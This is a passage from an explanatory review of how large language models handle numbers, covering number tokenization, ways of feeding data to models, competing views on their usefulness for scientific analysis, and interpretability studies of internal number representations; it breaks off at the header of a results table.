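# Can scientific data analysis use the numerical ability of large language models?

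## What numerical competence means for a language model

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. The training text contains prices, dates, worked sums and tables of measurements, so the model picks up some ability with numbers along with the language. This ability covers several skills, and a model may have some without others, so its usefulness for scientific data analysis depends on which skills are meant.

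Suppose a chemist measures how much potassium nitrate dissolves in 100 grams of water at five temperatures, and pastes the readings into a chatbot.

| Temperature (°C) | Dissolved salt (g) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 20.9 |
| 20 | 31.6 |
| 30 | 45.8 |
| 40 | 63.9 |
| 50 | 85.5 |

The chemist asks for the mean of the right-hand column and for a prediction at 60 °C.

To handle either request well, the model must represent quantities, which means treating 85.5 as larger than 63.9, and 20.9 as equal to 2.09 × 10¹. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) requires a model's internal representation of a number to preserve its order and size, and to be the same for different ways of writing one value, such as 0.5, 1/2, 5 × 10⁻¹ and 50%. Measurements also have units, so a model must combine numeral and unit before it can compare measurements. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific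 and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 110 cm, which is shorter than 1.2 m although its numeral is larger.

Finding the mean of the readings takes calculation. They sum to 247.7, so the only correct answer is a fifth of that, 49.54. A model can represent quantities well and still calculate badly. Ni gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 tasks of both kinds, and every model scored higher on representing than on calculating. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap was about 0.19 for shorter numbers and 0.27 for longer ones. The gap may mean little more than that comparing two numbers is easier than multiplying them, but it is still a good reason not to infer one skill from the other.

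Predicting the value at 60 °C is a different kind of task because no rule determines the answer in advance. A straight line through the five readings gives 98.0 grams. Continuing the pattern of growing steps between readings (10.7, 14.2, 18.1, 21.6) gives about 111. The handbook value is about 110, and a model trained on the handbook could produce it without using the table. Estimating from data can therefore draw on calculation, a guess about the shape of the relationship, and remembered knowledge, and a good answer alone is not enough to tell which of these the model used.

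Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, addressed this ambiguity by showing models the same tables with and without variable names. Without the names, the data are anonymised and the model has only the numbers to use. The task is otherwise a tidier form of the chemist's request. The prompt contains some rows with known outcomes and one row without, and the model must return a single number.

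Estimates also need their own yardstick, since an estimate can be close without being right. The usual choice is R², the share of the variation in the data that a prediction explains:

R² = 1 − (A / B)

Here A is the sum of the squared gaps between predictions and measurements, and B is the sum of the squared gaps between the measurements and their own mean. Perfect predictions make A zero and R² equal to 1. Guessing the mean every time makes A equal to B, so R² is 0. Worse predictions make R² negative, with no lower limit. When Ma and colleagues gave five models neither variable names nor example rows, the median R² was −13.4. A high R² can mislead. For the chemist's straight line, A is 47.2 and B is 2,655.4, so R² on the five readings is 0.98, but the line misses the handbook value at 60 °C by 12 grams. This is why Ma and colleagues computed R² on rows whose outcomes the models had not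 seen.

### How a language model works

A language model reads text as tokens rather than characters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary of typically around 100,000 entries. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* shows "tiktoken is great!" split into six tokens: "t", "ikt", "oken", " is", " great" and "!". The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. The lookup table does not link the vector for 153 to the vector for 154. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, ask how many times 153 would have to appear in the training text before a model could learn how it differs from 154.

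The vectors next pass through a stack of layers, the backbone. Heneka, Nieser and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models*, a paper by physicists for physicists, set out the steps. Each layer begins with attention, which lets tokens exchange information. From every token's vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are themselves vectors. It scores how relevant token *j* is to token *i* by multiplying the query of *i* with the key of *j* and scaling the result:

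score(*i*, *j*) = (*qᵢ* · *kⱼ*) / √*d*

where *d* is the length of the query. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and token *i* receives the correspondingly weighted sum of the values. Through attention, the vector at the end of the chemist's question can take in readings that stand dozens of tokens earlier. Information flows in one direction only, since the layer blocks every token from attending to the tokens after it. A second step in the layer then transforms each vector on its own. The vector that stands for a token at a given layer is that token's activation, and much of the research on how models handle numbers consists of looking inside activations.

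After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks a token, adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

Pretraining sets the weights, the adjustable numbers inside all these steps. Developers run the model over between 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴ tokens of text and adjust the weights so that it assigns more probability to the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which does not depend on numerical distance. If the next token is 52, putting probability on 53 raises the penalty as much as putting the same probability on 900. Developers usually then train the model further on smaller, curated sets of examples, and the weights stay fixed while people use it.

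The rows of the chemist's table serve as in-context examples, which are input and output pairs in the prompt that the model uses to predict a new case. The model's weights do not change, so it learns nothing permanent from the table. Ma and colleagues supplied between 0 and 100 examples.

### How numbers become tokens

Early tokenizers treated digits like any other text and gave tokens to frequent strings. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) reports that in GPT-3's vocabulary a number such as 710 could have its own token while 711 had none, and that numbers of the same length were split in different places. Most developers now either group digits in threes from the left, with any remainder forming a shorter group, or give every digit its own token.

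| As typed | Groups of up to three | One token per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1234 | `123` `4` | `1` `2` `3` `4` |
| 12345 | `123` `45` | `1` `2` `3` `4` `5` |
| 123456 | `123` `456` | `1` `2` `3` `4` `5` `6` |
| 45.8 | `45` `.` `8` | `4` `5` `.` `8` |
| 6.02e23 | `6` `.` `02` `e` `23` | `6` `.` `0` `2` `e` `2` `3` |

The token `123` begins all three whole numbers in the table but stands for a different amount in each: 123 tens in 1234, 123 hundreds in 12345, and 123 thousands in 123456. In a number of *d* digits, with *d* at least 3, the first group counts units of 10^(*d*−3). *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into the model Llama 3.1, identifies this dependence on length as an obstacle to learning. Attention makes the problem worse because it runs only backward, so the model processes `123` without information about the number's length, and only later tokens can represent its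 full size. Single-digit tokens have the same problem (the leading 1 of 12345 could also be the start of 17), but each covers exactly one column.

Singh and Strouse illustrate the awkwardness with the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. The two inputs begin with the groups `830` and `352`, which count ten-thousands, while the answer begins with `118`, which counts hundred-thousands. Writing the numbers with commas, as in 8,302,080, lines the groups up from the right, and Singh and Strouse found that the GPT models of 2023 added more accurately with commas.

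Unlike the digits before a decimal point, those after it stay aligned with place value when grouped from the left, because tenths always come first. But the groups vary in length, so 9.11 and 9.9 end in the tokens `11` and `9`. Ni blames this for the well-known mistake of calling 9.11 the larger number. In scientific notation, the exponent at the end mostly determines a number's size, so the `23` in 6.02e23 matters far more than the `6`.

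Developers split numbers into tokens in different ways. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-rithmetic* that GPT-4o and GPT-5 use three-digit groups, while Gemma 3 and, on strong evidence, Gemini 2.5 use single digits. They infer that Claude Opus 4.1 also uses three-digit groups, because its token count rises by one for every three digits added to a number. Dutulescu and colleagues note that Meta's early Llama models used single digits and its later ones use groups. Alibaba's Qwen models use single digits. According to Sasaki and colleagues, Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mainly groups digits in threes on each side of the decimal point. One consideration is length, since a thousand six-digit readings take 2,000 tokens in three-digit groups and 6,000 as single digits, not counting spaces or separators.

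### Four routes for data

The chemist typed digits into a prompt and asked for an answer. This is one of four ways to give a model data, and results for one are weak evidence about the others.

A model gives a direct answer when it replies without writing intermediate steps. Bie and colleagues prompt for this with "Write just the answer." To give the mean of the solubility readings this way, the model would have to do all the adding and dividing inside its layers before writing `49`. Users of commercial models cannot be sure they are getting a direct answer. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) told the models they tested not to use a calculator, Python or any other tool. They could not see what the companies' systems did before replying, so they treat those scores as an upper bound.

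Written reasoning lets the model write out its steps before it answers. It might write 20.9 + 31.6 = 52.5, then 52.5 + 45.8 = 98.3, and so on until it reaches the total, 247.7, and the mean, 49.54. Each partial sum stays in the text for the next step to use. This mostly helps with calculation. When Ni raised the thinking setting of Gemini 3 from its lowest to its highest level, scores on the longer numbers rose by 0.287 for calculating tasks and 0.093 for representing ones. The smaller gain on representing tasks fits the fact that written reasoning doesn't change how the tokenizer split the input. The reasoning can also be long, and Kreitner and colleagues found models using between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single hard calculation.

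With tool use, a separate program does the arithmetic. The model writes code, such as a short Python script, a computer runs it, and the model receives the output as text. The program adds correctly, but the model must still choose the right calculation and, if the readings are in the prompt, copy them into the script token by token. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro made errors even with code execution on, either because it did not use the tool or because it miscopied the result. If the script loads the data from a file, the model may never read the numbers.

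A connector is a small trained network that converts measurements directly into the kind of vectors the backbone processes, without writing them as digits. A second connector can convert the backbone's output into predictions. Heneka and colleagues used connectors on simulated sky maps, reasoning that such data would make sequences too long to handle if written as text.

Intrinsic numerical competence is what a model can do with numbers using only its own weights, without a calculator or code. It includes both direct answers and written reasoning. Kreitner and colleagues would define it more narrowly, since they call both reasoning chains and tools "crutches" and want the calculation to take place inside the network. But a model that reasons in writing still uses only its own weights, and it matters little to a scientist whether the intermediate results are written out. Tool use does not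 count, although the model must itself choose the right calculation.

The connector is a difficult case because its weights are new and trained on the scientist's own kind of data. No outside program does any arithmetic, but a good result might still come entirely from those weights. Heneka and colleagues therefore ran the same system with the backbone's weights randomised. Only the margin by which the pretrained backbone does better can count as the language model's contribution.

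## Four answers to the question

Researchers who agree that language models can handle numbers in some way still disagree about how, and so about what the models offer a scientist with data. Some attribute this to a general ability with numbers, others to knowledge of the subject, and others to the backbone's ability to relate distant parts of a sequence. The most sceptical answer is that nobody should rely on the models' arithmetic, whatever else they offer. Several papers support more than one of these answers.

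### The ability is in the weights

The most optimistic answer is that pretraining already gives models a usable ability with numbers, and the remaining problem is to draw it out. Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) argued this early, in *From Words to Numbers*. They gave models in-context examples computed from a formula and asked them to predict the output for a new input. They invented some of the formulas themselves, so the models were unlikely to have seen the data before. The models beat crude rules such as guessing the average or repeating the last output, which suggests that they were doing something more sophisticated. The best models rivalled standard statistical learning methods.

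Vacareanu and colleagues hypothesise that very capable models emerge from pretraining as "online meta-learners", systems that have learned how to learn from examples as they arrive. This is plausible because text is full of tables, price lists and sequences in which each entry follows from the earlier ones, and a model that picks up the rule from context will predict the next token better. But they offer no theory of how the models do this, and they concede that their precautions do not entirely rule out earlier exposure to similar data.

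One reason for doubt is that pretraining penalises wrong tokens without regard to numerical distance, which might seem to make a language model a poor estimator. Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Processes*, show how to get a proper numerical estimate out of token probabilities anyway. If each digit is a token, the chance that a model's answer *y* lies between 1.0 and 1.1 is

P(1.0 ≤ *y* < 1.1) = p(1) × p(. | 1) × p(0 | 1.)

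where each factor is the probability of the next token given those before it. Further digits narrow the interval, so the model defines a whole distribution over numbers, and a single reply discards most of it. Requeima and colleagues therefore draw many answers and take the median. They also sort the examples by distance from the new case. On one test function, these changes cut a small model's average error by nearly three quarters compared with the earlier prompting method. A poor score may thus reflect the prompt as much as the model.

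Two studies, if their results hold up, show that a model's activations contain more numerical information than its written answers convey. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked small open models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models answered correctly 50 to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A probe, a simple model trained to read a quantity out of activations, recovered the right answer from the same models more than 90% of the time. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained probes to predict the number a model was about to write, and the spread of answers it would give over many tries, before it had written a digit.

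This answer has two weak points. First, a probe can extract information that the model itself never uses, and Yuchi and colleagues say that they studied representation, not use. The probes of Piskorz and colleagues recover what the model will predict, which may be wrong. Second, Yuchi and colleagues closed most of the gap by fine-tuning, meaning further training on the task itself. This is consistent with the claim that the ability is in the weights, but it is evidence against the claim that a good prompt is enough to draw it out.

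### Knowledge of the subject does the work

Requeima and colleagues argue that a language model's predictions can be useful even though the model is slow, expensive and sometimes inconsistent. They attribute this mostly to what the model has learned from text about the thing being measured, and little to its ability to calculate. For example, prices rarely fall below zero, some sensors stop responding above a certain value, and most trends level off eventually. Such facts are easy to put in words but hard to build into a statistical model, and a language model has learned many of them.

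Ma and colleagues give the idea a precise form. Let *h* stand for a possible relationship between the inputs and the outcome. Bayes' rule then says how names and examples should combine:

P(*h* | names, examples) ∝ P(*h* | names) × P(examples | *h*)

The first factor on the right is the prior, which is how plausible the relationship is given only the variables' names. The other is the likelihood, which is how well the relationship accounts for the examples. Suppose the chemist had taken one reading, 31.6 grams at 20 °C. With only that number, there is no reason to predict anything but 31.6 at 60 °C. The words "potassium nitrate" and "temperature" add the knowledge that this salt is much more soluble in hot water.

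The prior supplies a direction and a rough shape but not exact values, so column names should predict poorly without any examples. They should help a great deal with a handful of examples and hardly matter with a hundred, because the examples are then enough on their own. Ma and colleagues report this pattern. They also report that names lose nearly all their usefulness when attached to the wrong columns. This must happen if the argument is right, since knowledge about temperature doesn't help with a column of pressures. They call the match between names and values "semantic grounding".

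This appeals to scientists because many fields have small tables in which each row requires an experiment. But the same mechanism can be a drawback when new observations depart from established knowledge, as they often do. Ma and colleagues warn that a model with a strong prior may discount such observations. A chemist with an unusual sample would then get a prediction biased towards the handbook value.

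Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff (2026), in *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers*, reach a similar view from a different task, choosing which experiment to run next. The model proposes inputs, receives their scores, and has a limited number of attempts to find the best one. On mathematical test functions, Claude Opus 5 was competitive with a standard statistical optimiser, but Hu and colleagues call its performance "brittle". It got worse on the harder functions when they disguised them by shuffling, flipping and stretching the axes, partly because the model had recognised famous functions in their plain form. When the task was to improve molecules written as strings of text, the model beat many specialised methods, though not the best ones. This result does not show that knowledge of chemistry made the difference, because molecules written this way are also discrete strings, the format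 language models always work in. Hu and colleagues attribute the result to the task's resemblance to training data.

Someone who believes in a general numerical ability can reasonably reply that, even in the experiments of Ma and colleagues, predictions from anonymised data improved steadily as examples accumulated, which subject knowledge cannot explain. The disagreement is therefore about how much numerical ability and subject knowledge each contribute, and in particular how well a model can predict without the names.

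### Keep the backbone and drop the digits

Heneka and colleagues start from the size of the data. One of their simulated sky maps is a block of 140 × 140 × 2,350 points, or about 46 million values. Even at one token per value, that is roughly 1,400 times the longest sequence their language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, can accept. Prompting might draw out some numerical ability, but it can't be used on measurements of this size. A connector avoids the problem by packing many values into one vector. For one of their tasks, a square patch of 196 neighbouring points takes up one position in the sequence.

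It's less obvious why a backbone trained on text should help with maps of hydrogen. The argument is that a backbone handles vectors rather than words, and that training on language teaches it to relate items that are far apart. That training takes enormous computing resources, which developers have already used and physicists cannot match. The largest open datasets for pretraining in particle physics hold around 100 million jets (sprays of particles from collisions), and studies of sky maps typically have tens of thousands of simulations, whereas language models learn from trillions of words. Heneka and colleagues ask whether the larger scale of language training can make up for the difference between words and measurements.

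This argument does not require a model to be able to add, or even to have a sense of quantity. If the argument is right, weights learned from text are useful for numerical data, but not necessarily because of the model's own numerical ability. The run with a randomised backbone directly tests whether the learned weights help.

Pretrained weights improved the results in both tasks that Heneka and colleagues tried. The researchers still conclude only that each application must be judged on whether the gains justify using a language model. The natural alternative is a network trained from scratch on the measurements, and in one of the two tasks a network of this kind, with about a million weights, did better than the language model.

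### Models' own arithmetic is not to be trusted

Much data analysis consists of calculations with one right answer, and small error rates in each step add up. The standard deviation of 100 readings takes about 400 elementary operations. If a model got each one right 99.9% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole calculation right about two times in three (0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67). The wrong answers would look just like the right ones. Ni calls this a "weakest link" problem, because one wrong intermediate number spoils otherwise perfect reasoning.

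Ni also offers an account of why models fail. It draws on the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990: a system that only shuffles symbols, with no link to what they stand for, cannot acquire their meanings. It also draws on the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who holds that people combine an approximate sense of quantity with an exact system for working on digits. In Ni's framework a model has numerical grounding if it meets two conditions:

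- **Representational grounding:** the model's internal representations preserve order, size and equality between formats, as above.
- **Procedural grounding:** the model carries out arithmetic in agreement with its mathematical definition, even on numbers longer or larger than any in its training.

Ni classifies the mistake about 9.11 and 9.9 as a failure to represent numbers correctly, and breakdowns on long sums as failures to carry out a procedure. Written reasoning helps more with procedural failures than with representational ones.

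The findings of Yuchi and colleagues do not fit this scheme well. In the models they probed, activations preserved the size of numbers across two notations, at least approximately, yet the models compared the numbers badly. By Ni's definition, the models had largely sound representations, but they failed a task that the framework classes as representational. Ni scores models by their answers, and answers alone cannot show whether a model lacks a representation or has one and fails to use it.

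Those who distrust models' arithmetic disagree about what to do. Bie and colleagues accept that tools or targeted training could probably fix addition. But transformers, the type of network behind these models, can in principle add exactly, and addition needs only a few simple operations. Models have still not learned a reliable method, and larger ones make fewer errors but still make some. Bie and colleagues argue that if so simple a weakness has survived, there are probably others that nobody has noticed, and patching them one at a time will not produce a reliable general system. They therefore call for "new model designs, data sources, and training strategies" if models are to add without tools. They also suggest that language models may be the wrong choice for problems with a single correct answer.

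New designs are little help to someone who has to analyse data now, because changes to tokenizers and network design that work well in models trained from scratch often cannot be added to an existing model. Ni calls this the "Pretrained-Model Constraint". For high-reliability work, Ni recommends that the model write code and a separate program run it. Tool use still requires representational grounding, but "relocates" that need to setting up the calculation. Scientists also benefit because colleagues can read a script and run it again. Unnoticed weaknesses are then much less of a worry in the arithmetic, but they remain a worry in the choice of analysis, which no library will check.

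A third answer, proposed in *IGC*, is to put a module for exact arithmetic inside the network. Bie and colleagues cite an earlier system, OccamLLM (Dugan and colleagues, 2024), which aims at exact arithmetic in a single step. Such a module could produce a result in one pass through the layers, without thousands of tokens of reasoning or a call to another program. However, it performs only the operations its designers built in, and a chemist fitting a curve needs more than the four basic ones.

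### Where the answers part

Four changes to the chemist's task would help to distinguish these views. Proponents of the views make some of the predictions in the table, and the others follow from the arguments above. Replacing the backbone's weights with random ones is informative only when trained connectors surround the backbone, since under every view a chatbot with random weights would produce gibberish.

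| What the view stresses | Numbers get longer | Variable names disappear | Random weights replace pretrained ones | The model may run code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability with numbers | Estimates worsen somewhat | Little loss, given enough examples | The ability vanishes | Exact steps improve, estimates much less |
| Knowledge of the subject | Little effect | Large loss with few examples, small loss with many | The knowledge vanishes | Fits improve, but names still help in choosing what to fit |
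| A reusable backbone | No effect, because the data never become digits | No effect, because the backbone needs no labels | Performance falls even though the connectors train afresh | No effect on what the backbone contributes |
| Untrustworthy arithmetic | Errors rise sharply | No effect on sums | Little to learn, since pretrained weights already miscalculate | Most miscalculations vanish; misreading, miscopying and unnoticed weaknesses remain |

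## How models represent numbers internally

If pretraining gives a model numerical ability, its activations must contain information about quantities that later layers can use. Researchers look for this information in open models because companies do not release the activations of commercial ones. Most of this work covers whole numbers below 1,000, which are an easier case than a column of measurements.

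### Three ways to look inside

To train a probe, researchers run the model on many numbers, save the activation for each at one layer, and fit a formula that turns activations back into numbers. The simplest is a linear probe:

estimate = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the activation, and the researchers fit *w* and *b*. The probe succeeds only if it also works on numbers left out of the fitting. An activation in a mid-sized model has around 4,000 components, so *w* has as many adjustable weights and can fit a short list of numbers whatever the activations contain. For example, the probe in Cacioli (2026), *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, fitted a list of 26 numbers perfectly at every layer.

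Fourier analysis looks for patterns that repeat along the number line. Researchers collect the activations *h*(*n*) for *N* consecutive numbers and compute, for a period *T*,

F(*T*) = (1/√*N*) × Σ *h*(*n*) · e^(−2πi*n*/*T*)

The exponential completes one circle every *T* numbers, so components of the activation that repeat with period *T* add up, while the others mostly cancel. A repeating pattern therefore shows up as a spike at its period.

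Researchers test whether the model uses the information these methods detect by changing an activation and checking how the answer changes. In activation patching, for example, they might save the activation for 64 while the model computes 64 + 23, then substitute it for the activation for 12 while the model computes 12 + 23. If the answer moves from 35 towards 87, the saved activation contained information the model uses to add.

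### A line and four circles

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) applied these methods to GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have between 6 and 8 billion parameters. It tested them on the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Each of these numbers is a single token in all three models. Llama got 98.0% of the sums right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%.

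GPT-J's activations had Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The direction in which they varied most also followed the size of the number in nearly a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two patterns, and added a period of 100, in one formula for the activation of a number *a*:

*h*(*a*) = *C* · *B*(*a*)

*B*(*a*) = [*a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), cos(2π*a*/5), sin(2π*a*/5), cos(2π*a*/10), sin(2π*a*/10), cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100)]

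*B*(*a*) is a list of nine values, which the fitted matrix *C* maps to the thousands of components in the activation. Eight of the values are periodic and are called Fourier features. They come in cosine and sine pairs, and each pair is a point on a circle. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the overall shape a generalised helix.

For 64, the period-10 entries are cos(2π × 6.4) = −0.81 and sin(2π × 6.4) = 0.59. The full codes for 64 and two other numbers are:

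| Number | Line | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | (1, 0) | (0.31, −0.95) | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.64, −0.77) |
| 65 | 65 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−0.59, −0.81) |
| 74 | 74 | (1, 0) | (0.31, −0.95) | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.06, −1.00) |

The numbers 64 and 65 are close together on the line and the largest circle, but on opposite sides of the period-2 circle. 64 and 74 have the same positions on three circles and differ only on the line and the largest circle. The small circles therefore distinguish neighbouring numbers, while the line and the largest circle give the rough size.

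A line alone would not represent numbers precisely enough for exact addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997. Over this range, that corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6, enough to confuse a number with its neighbours. Adding positions on the line gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

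To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers patched in the formula's reconstruction of an activation instead of the saved activation. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the correct sum, before softmax turns scores into probabilities. In GPT-J, the saved activation raised the score by 8.34 and the helix raised it by 7.21. The best nine-dimensional summary from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, raised it by 6.13. Deleting the helix from the activation harmed addition about as much as deleting the whole activation. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix to add. It combines the codes of the two inputs into a code for their sum.

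The evidence is weaker for other tasks and larger numbers. PCA did better than the helix on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and simple equations, so the activations contain useful structure that the helix misses. GPT-J's activations also jump at 100 along their main direction of variation, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. The period-2 spike is fragile too, since it appeared when the researchers analysed 360 numbers and vanished when they analysed 361.

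### Digits or sizes?

Levy and Geva (2024) argue in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that models store a number digit by digit. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers and got the total wrong, it was usually off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. A model that stored totals as rough sizes would miss by small amounts in either direction. Llama also compared pairs of numbers that differed in one digit. Its error rate was 6% when that was the units digit, 3% for tens and 8% for hundreds. If the model were comparing sizes, 121 and 122 should be much harder to tell apart than 121 and 921.

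They probed for a separate circle for each digit of a number, with the digit *t* at the angle 2π*t*/10. On numbers up to 2,000, these probes recovered every digit correctly 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Llama reads numbers in groups of up to three digits and Mistral reads one digit at a time, so this representation does not seem to depend on the tokenizer. Probes that put the whole value on a single circle succeeded less than 1% of the time.

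The digit code and the helix conflict less than they seem to. The helix's period-10 circle encodes the units digit exactly. Its period-100 circle encodes the tens digit only approximately, because numbers with the same tens digit, such as 60 to 69, are spread over 32.4 degrees instead of sharing one point. But the arcs for neighbouring tens digits start 36 degrees apart, so they don't overlap, and a probe for the tens digit would succeed on a pure helix too.

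Levy and Geva also gave Llama sums such as 375 + 0 and rotated its circular representation of one digit by half a turn, which should change that digit by 5. The model then gave exactly the intended number only 10 to 15% of the time, and came close in about half the cases. These rates are well above chance, but the model may also encode numbers in other ways.

One possibility is that models encode a number's overall size. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) looked for such a code with linear probes in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*. The title can mislead, because the probes predicted the logarithm of each number, not the number itself. A logarithmic scale spaces numbers by ratio, so 1 is as far from 10 as 10 is from 100, and large neighbours such as 850 and 851 nearly coincide.

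Whether this number line looks logarithmic depends partly on the method. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) projected activations onto a single direction and measured how the gaps between successive powers of ten grew. A growth factor of 10 means the line is evenly spaced, and a factor of 1 means it is logarithmic. For Mistral 7B, the factor was 1.05 along the direction PCA picked, but about 15, with a wide margin of error, along the direction a second method picked to best match the numbers themselves. As a control, they also tested random letter strings as long as the numbers. In Mistral, these fell into order almost as well as the numbers did, so part of the line may reflect length.

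Cacioli measured the distances between activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In Llama 3 8B, these distances correlated more strongly with differences in logarithms (rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96) than with ordinary differences (0.51 to 0.69). A logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short range, which would explain why some studies found a linear code. Cacioli concludes that digit structure is real but secondary. The choice of numbers limits this conclusion, because every tested number above 9 except 15 ends in 0, so the units-digit circle could hardly have shown up.

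The same activation can contain both a logarithmic size code and a set of digit circles, as the helix contains both a line and circles. The code and the circles may also matter at different depths. Cacioli found the logarithmic pattern strongest in the later layers, but pushing activations along the size direction changed Llama's comparisons mainly in the early layers, where it had 4.1 times the effect of a push in a random direction. In later layers the ratio was 1.2.

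### Why different models share a code

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The researchers ranked the periods in each model's number vectors by strength and found that the 63 strongest were the same in every model. They chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement. Fragments of ordinary words showed no such agreement.

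They also trained probes made entirely of sine waves on numbers in ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. In most models and layers, these probes recovered the exact value of unseen numbers from 0 to 999 more than 90% of the time. A probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on the others. Probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts did not carry over to ordinary sentences. This is a reason for caution about the helix and digit studies, which both used such prompts.

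Štefánik and colleagues tested whether the code affects answers by taking multiplications and divisions that models had got wrong and shifting the activations towards the sine-wave pattern of the right answer. This corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors. The method requires knowing the answer, so it isn't a practical remedy, but it shows that later layers use the pattern.

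"Universal" is still too strong. The models compared all give each number from 0 to 999 its own token. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) had already reported an exception in OLMo 2 32B. The later study left out models with more than 30 billion parameters because of hardware limits.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked why models come to share these periods. They found spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in large language models of several designs, in word vectors from the 2010s, and in a plain count of how often each number appears in text. The count involves no learning. It has these spikes because some numbers are written more often than others, in a pattern that repeats every ten numbers.

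Fu and colleagues prove that a spike is necessary but not sufficient for a model to tell digits apart, and a simplified version of their construction shows why. Suppose a model stored each number as a single value, its last digit plus *B* times the remaining digits. With *B* = 0.005, every number below 1,000 that ends in 4 is stored between 4 and 4.5, so the last digit is easy to read. With *B* = 1, the numbers 46, 55 and 64 are all stored as 10, so nothing can recover their last digits. The spike at period 10 is equally tall in both cases, because it depends only on the averages for each last digit, which stay one unit apart.

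The same thing happens in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained several designs on the same 10 billion tokens and tested whether a linear probe could read the last digit, scoring 0 for chance and 100 for perfection. A transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a taller spike and scored about 0. The training text mattered too:

- Replacing every number with one drawn at random, in proportion to how common it is, left the spikes intact but cut the transformer's score to chance.
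- Swapping the numbers in one passage for those in another, which breaks the link between numbers and the words around them, cut the score to 28.8.
- Allowing only one number in each training sequence gave 45.0, and allowing eight gave 77.2.

Models thus seem to learn usable digits from the words around a number and from other nearby numbers. They can also learn them from arithmetic. Transformers trained only on nine-digit addition learned the same periods, because adding three-digit groups and carrying the excess requires working with remainders. When numbers were written in base 15, the useful periods became 3, 5 and 15. The shared code therefore reflects the decimal system and gives little evidence of whether models share an understanding of quantity.

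These results weaken any argument that rests on Fourier spikes alone. They weaken Kantamneni and Tegmark's argument less, because the two showed by patching that GPT-J uses the periodic features when it adds.

### What survives for scientific numbers

The codes above are less reliable for the long numbers, decimals, exponents and units in scientific data. Štefánik and colleagues tried to read numbers of up to 18 digits from the activation of their last token. They recovered the group of digits just before that token 99% of the time, but accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth group back. The model can still use attention to retrieve the earlier digits from their own tokens, but no single activation holds the whole value. Some researchers try to remove this limitation by redesigning networks to store values exactly.

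Yuchi and colleagues studied how models represent decimals and scientific notation. They used linear probes to predict the logarithm of a number from the model's activation at its last token. On artificial prompts that mixed ordinary and scientific notation, the best probe for Mistral 7B had a median error of 2.3%. The result depended on the prompt format, and a probe trained on one notation did poorly on the other (an R² of 0.56 or 0.34, depending on which notation it was trained on, compared with more than 0.998 when trained on both). So the activation contains the size of 5.7 × 10², but not necessarily in the same form as the size of 570.

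They then ran the probe on numbers from real scientific papers. R² fell to 0.51, and the median error rose to 19%. For the chemist's reading of 85.5 grams, a 19% error would give an estimate of about 72 or 102, and half the errors were larger. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers in papers play many different roles, which models may encode differently. A more complex probe might do better, so the model's internal representation may be more accurate than the 19% error suggests.

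The gap mentioned earlier, between the comparisons that small models encode and the ones they state, comes from a test on 11,200 pairs of numbers with 2 to 9 digits. Yuchi and colleagues wrote one number of each pair in scientific notation and kept 1,600 pairs for testing. The models answered after seeing one worked example, while a linear probe, trained on 8,000 pairs, worked from the activation at the end of the question. The models were always right when both numbers had the same notation. With mixed notation, the percentages of correct answers were:

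| Model | Stated answer | Probe | Stated answer after fine-tuning |
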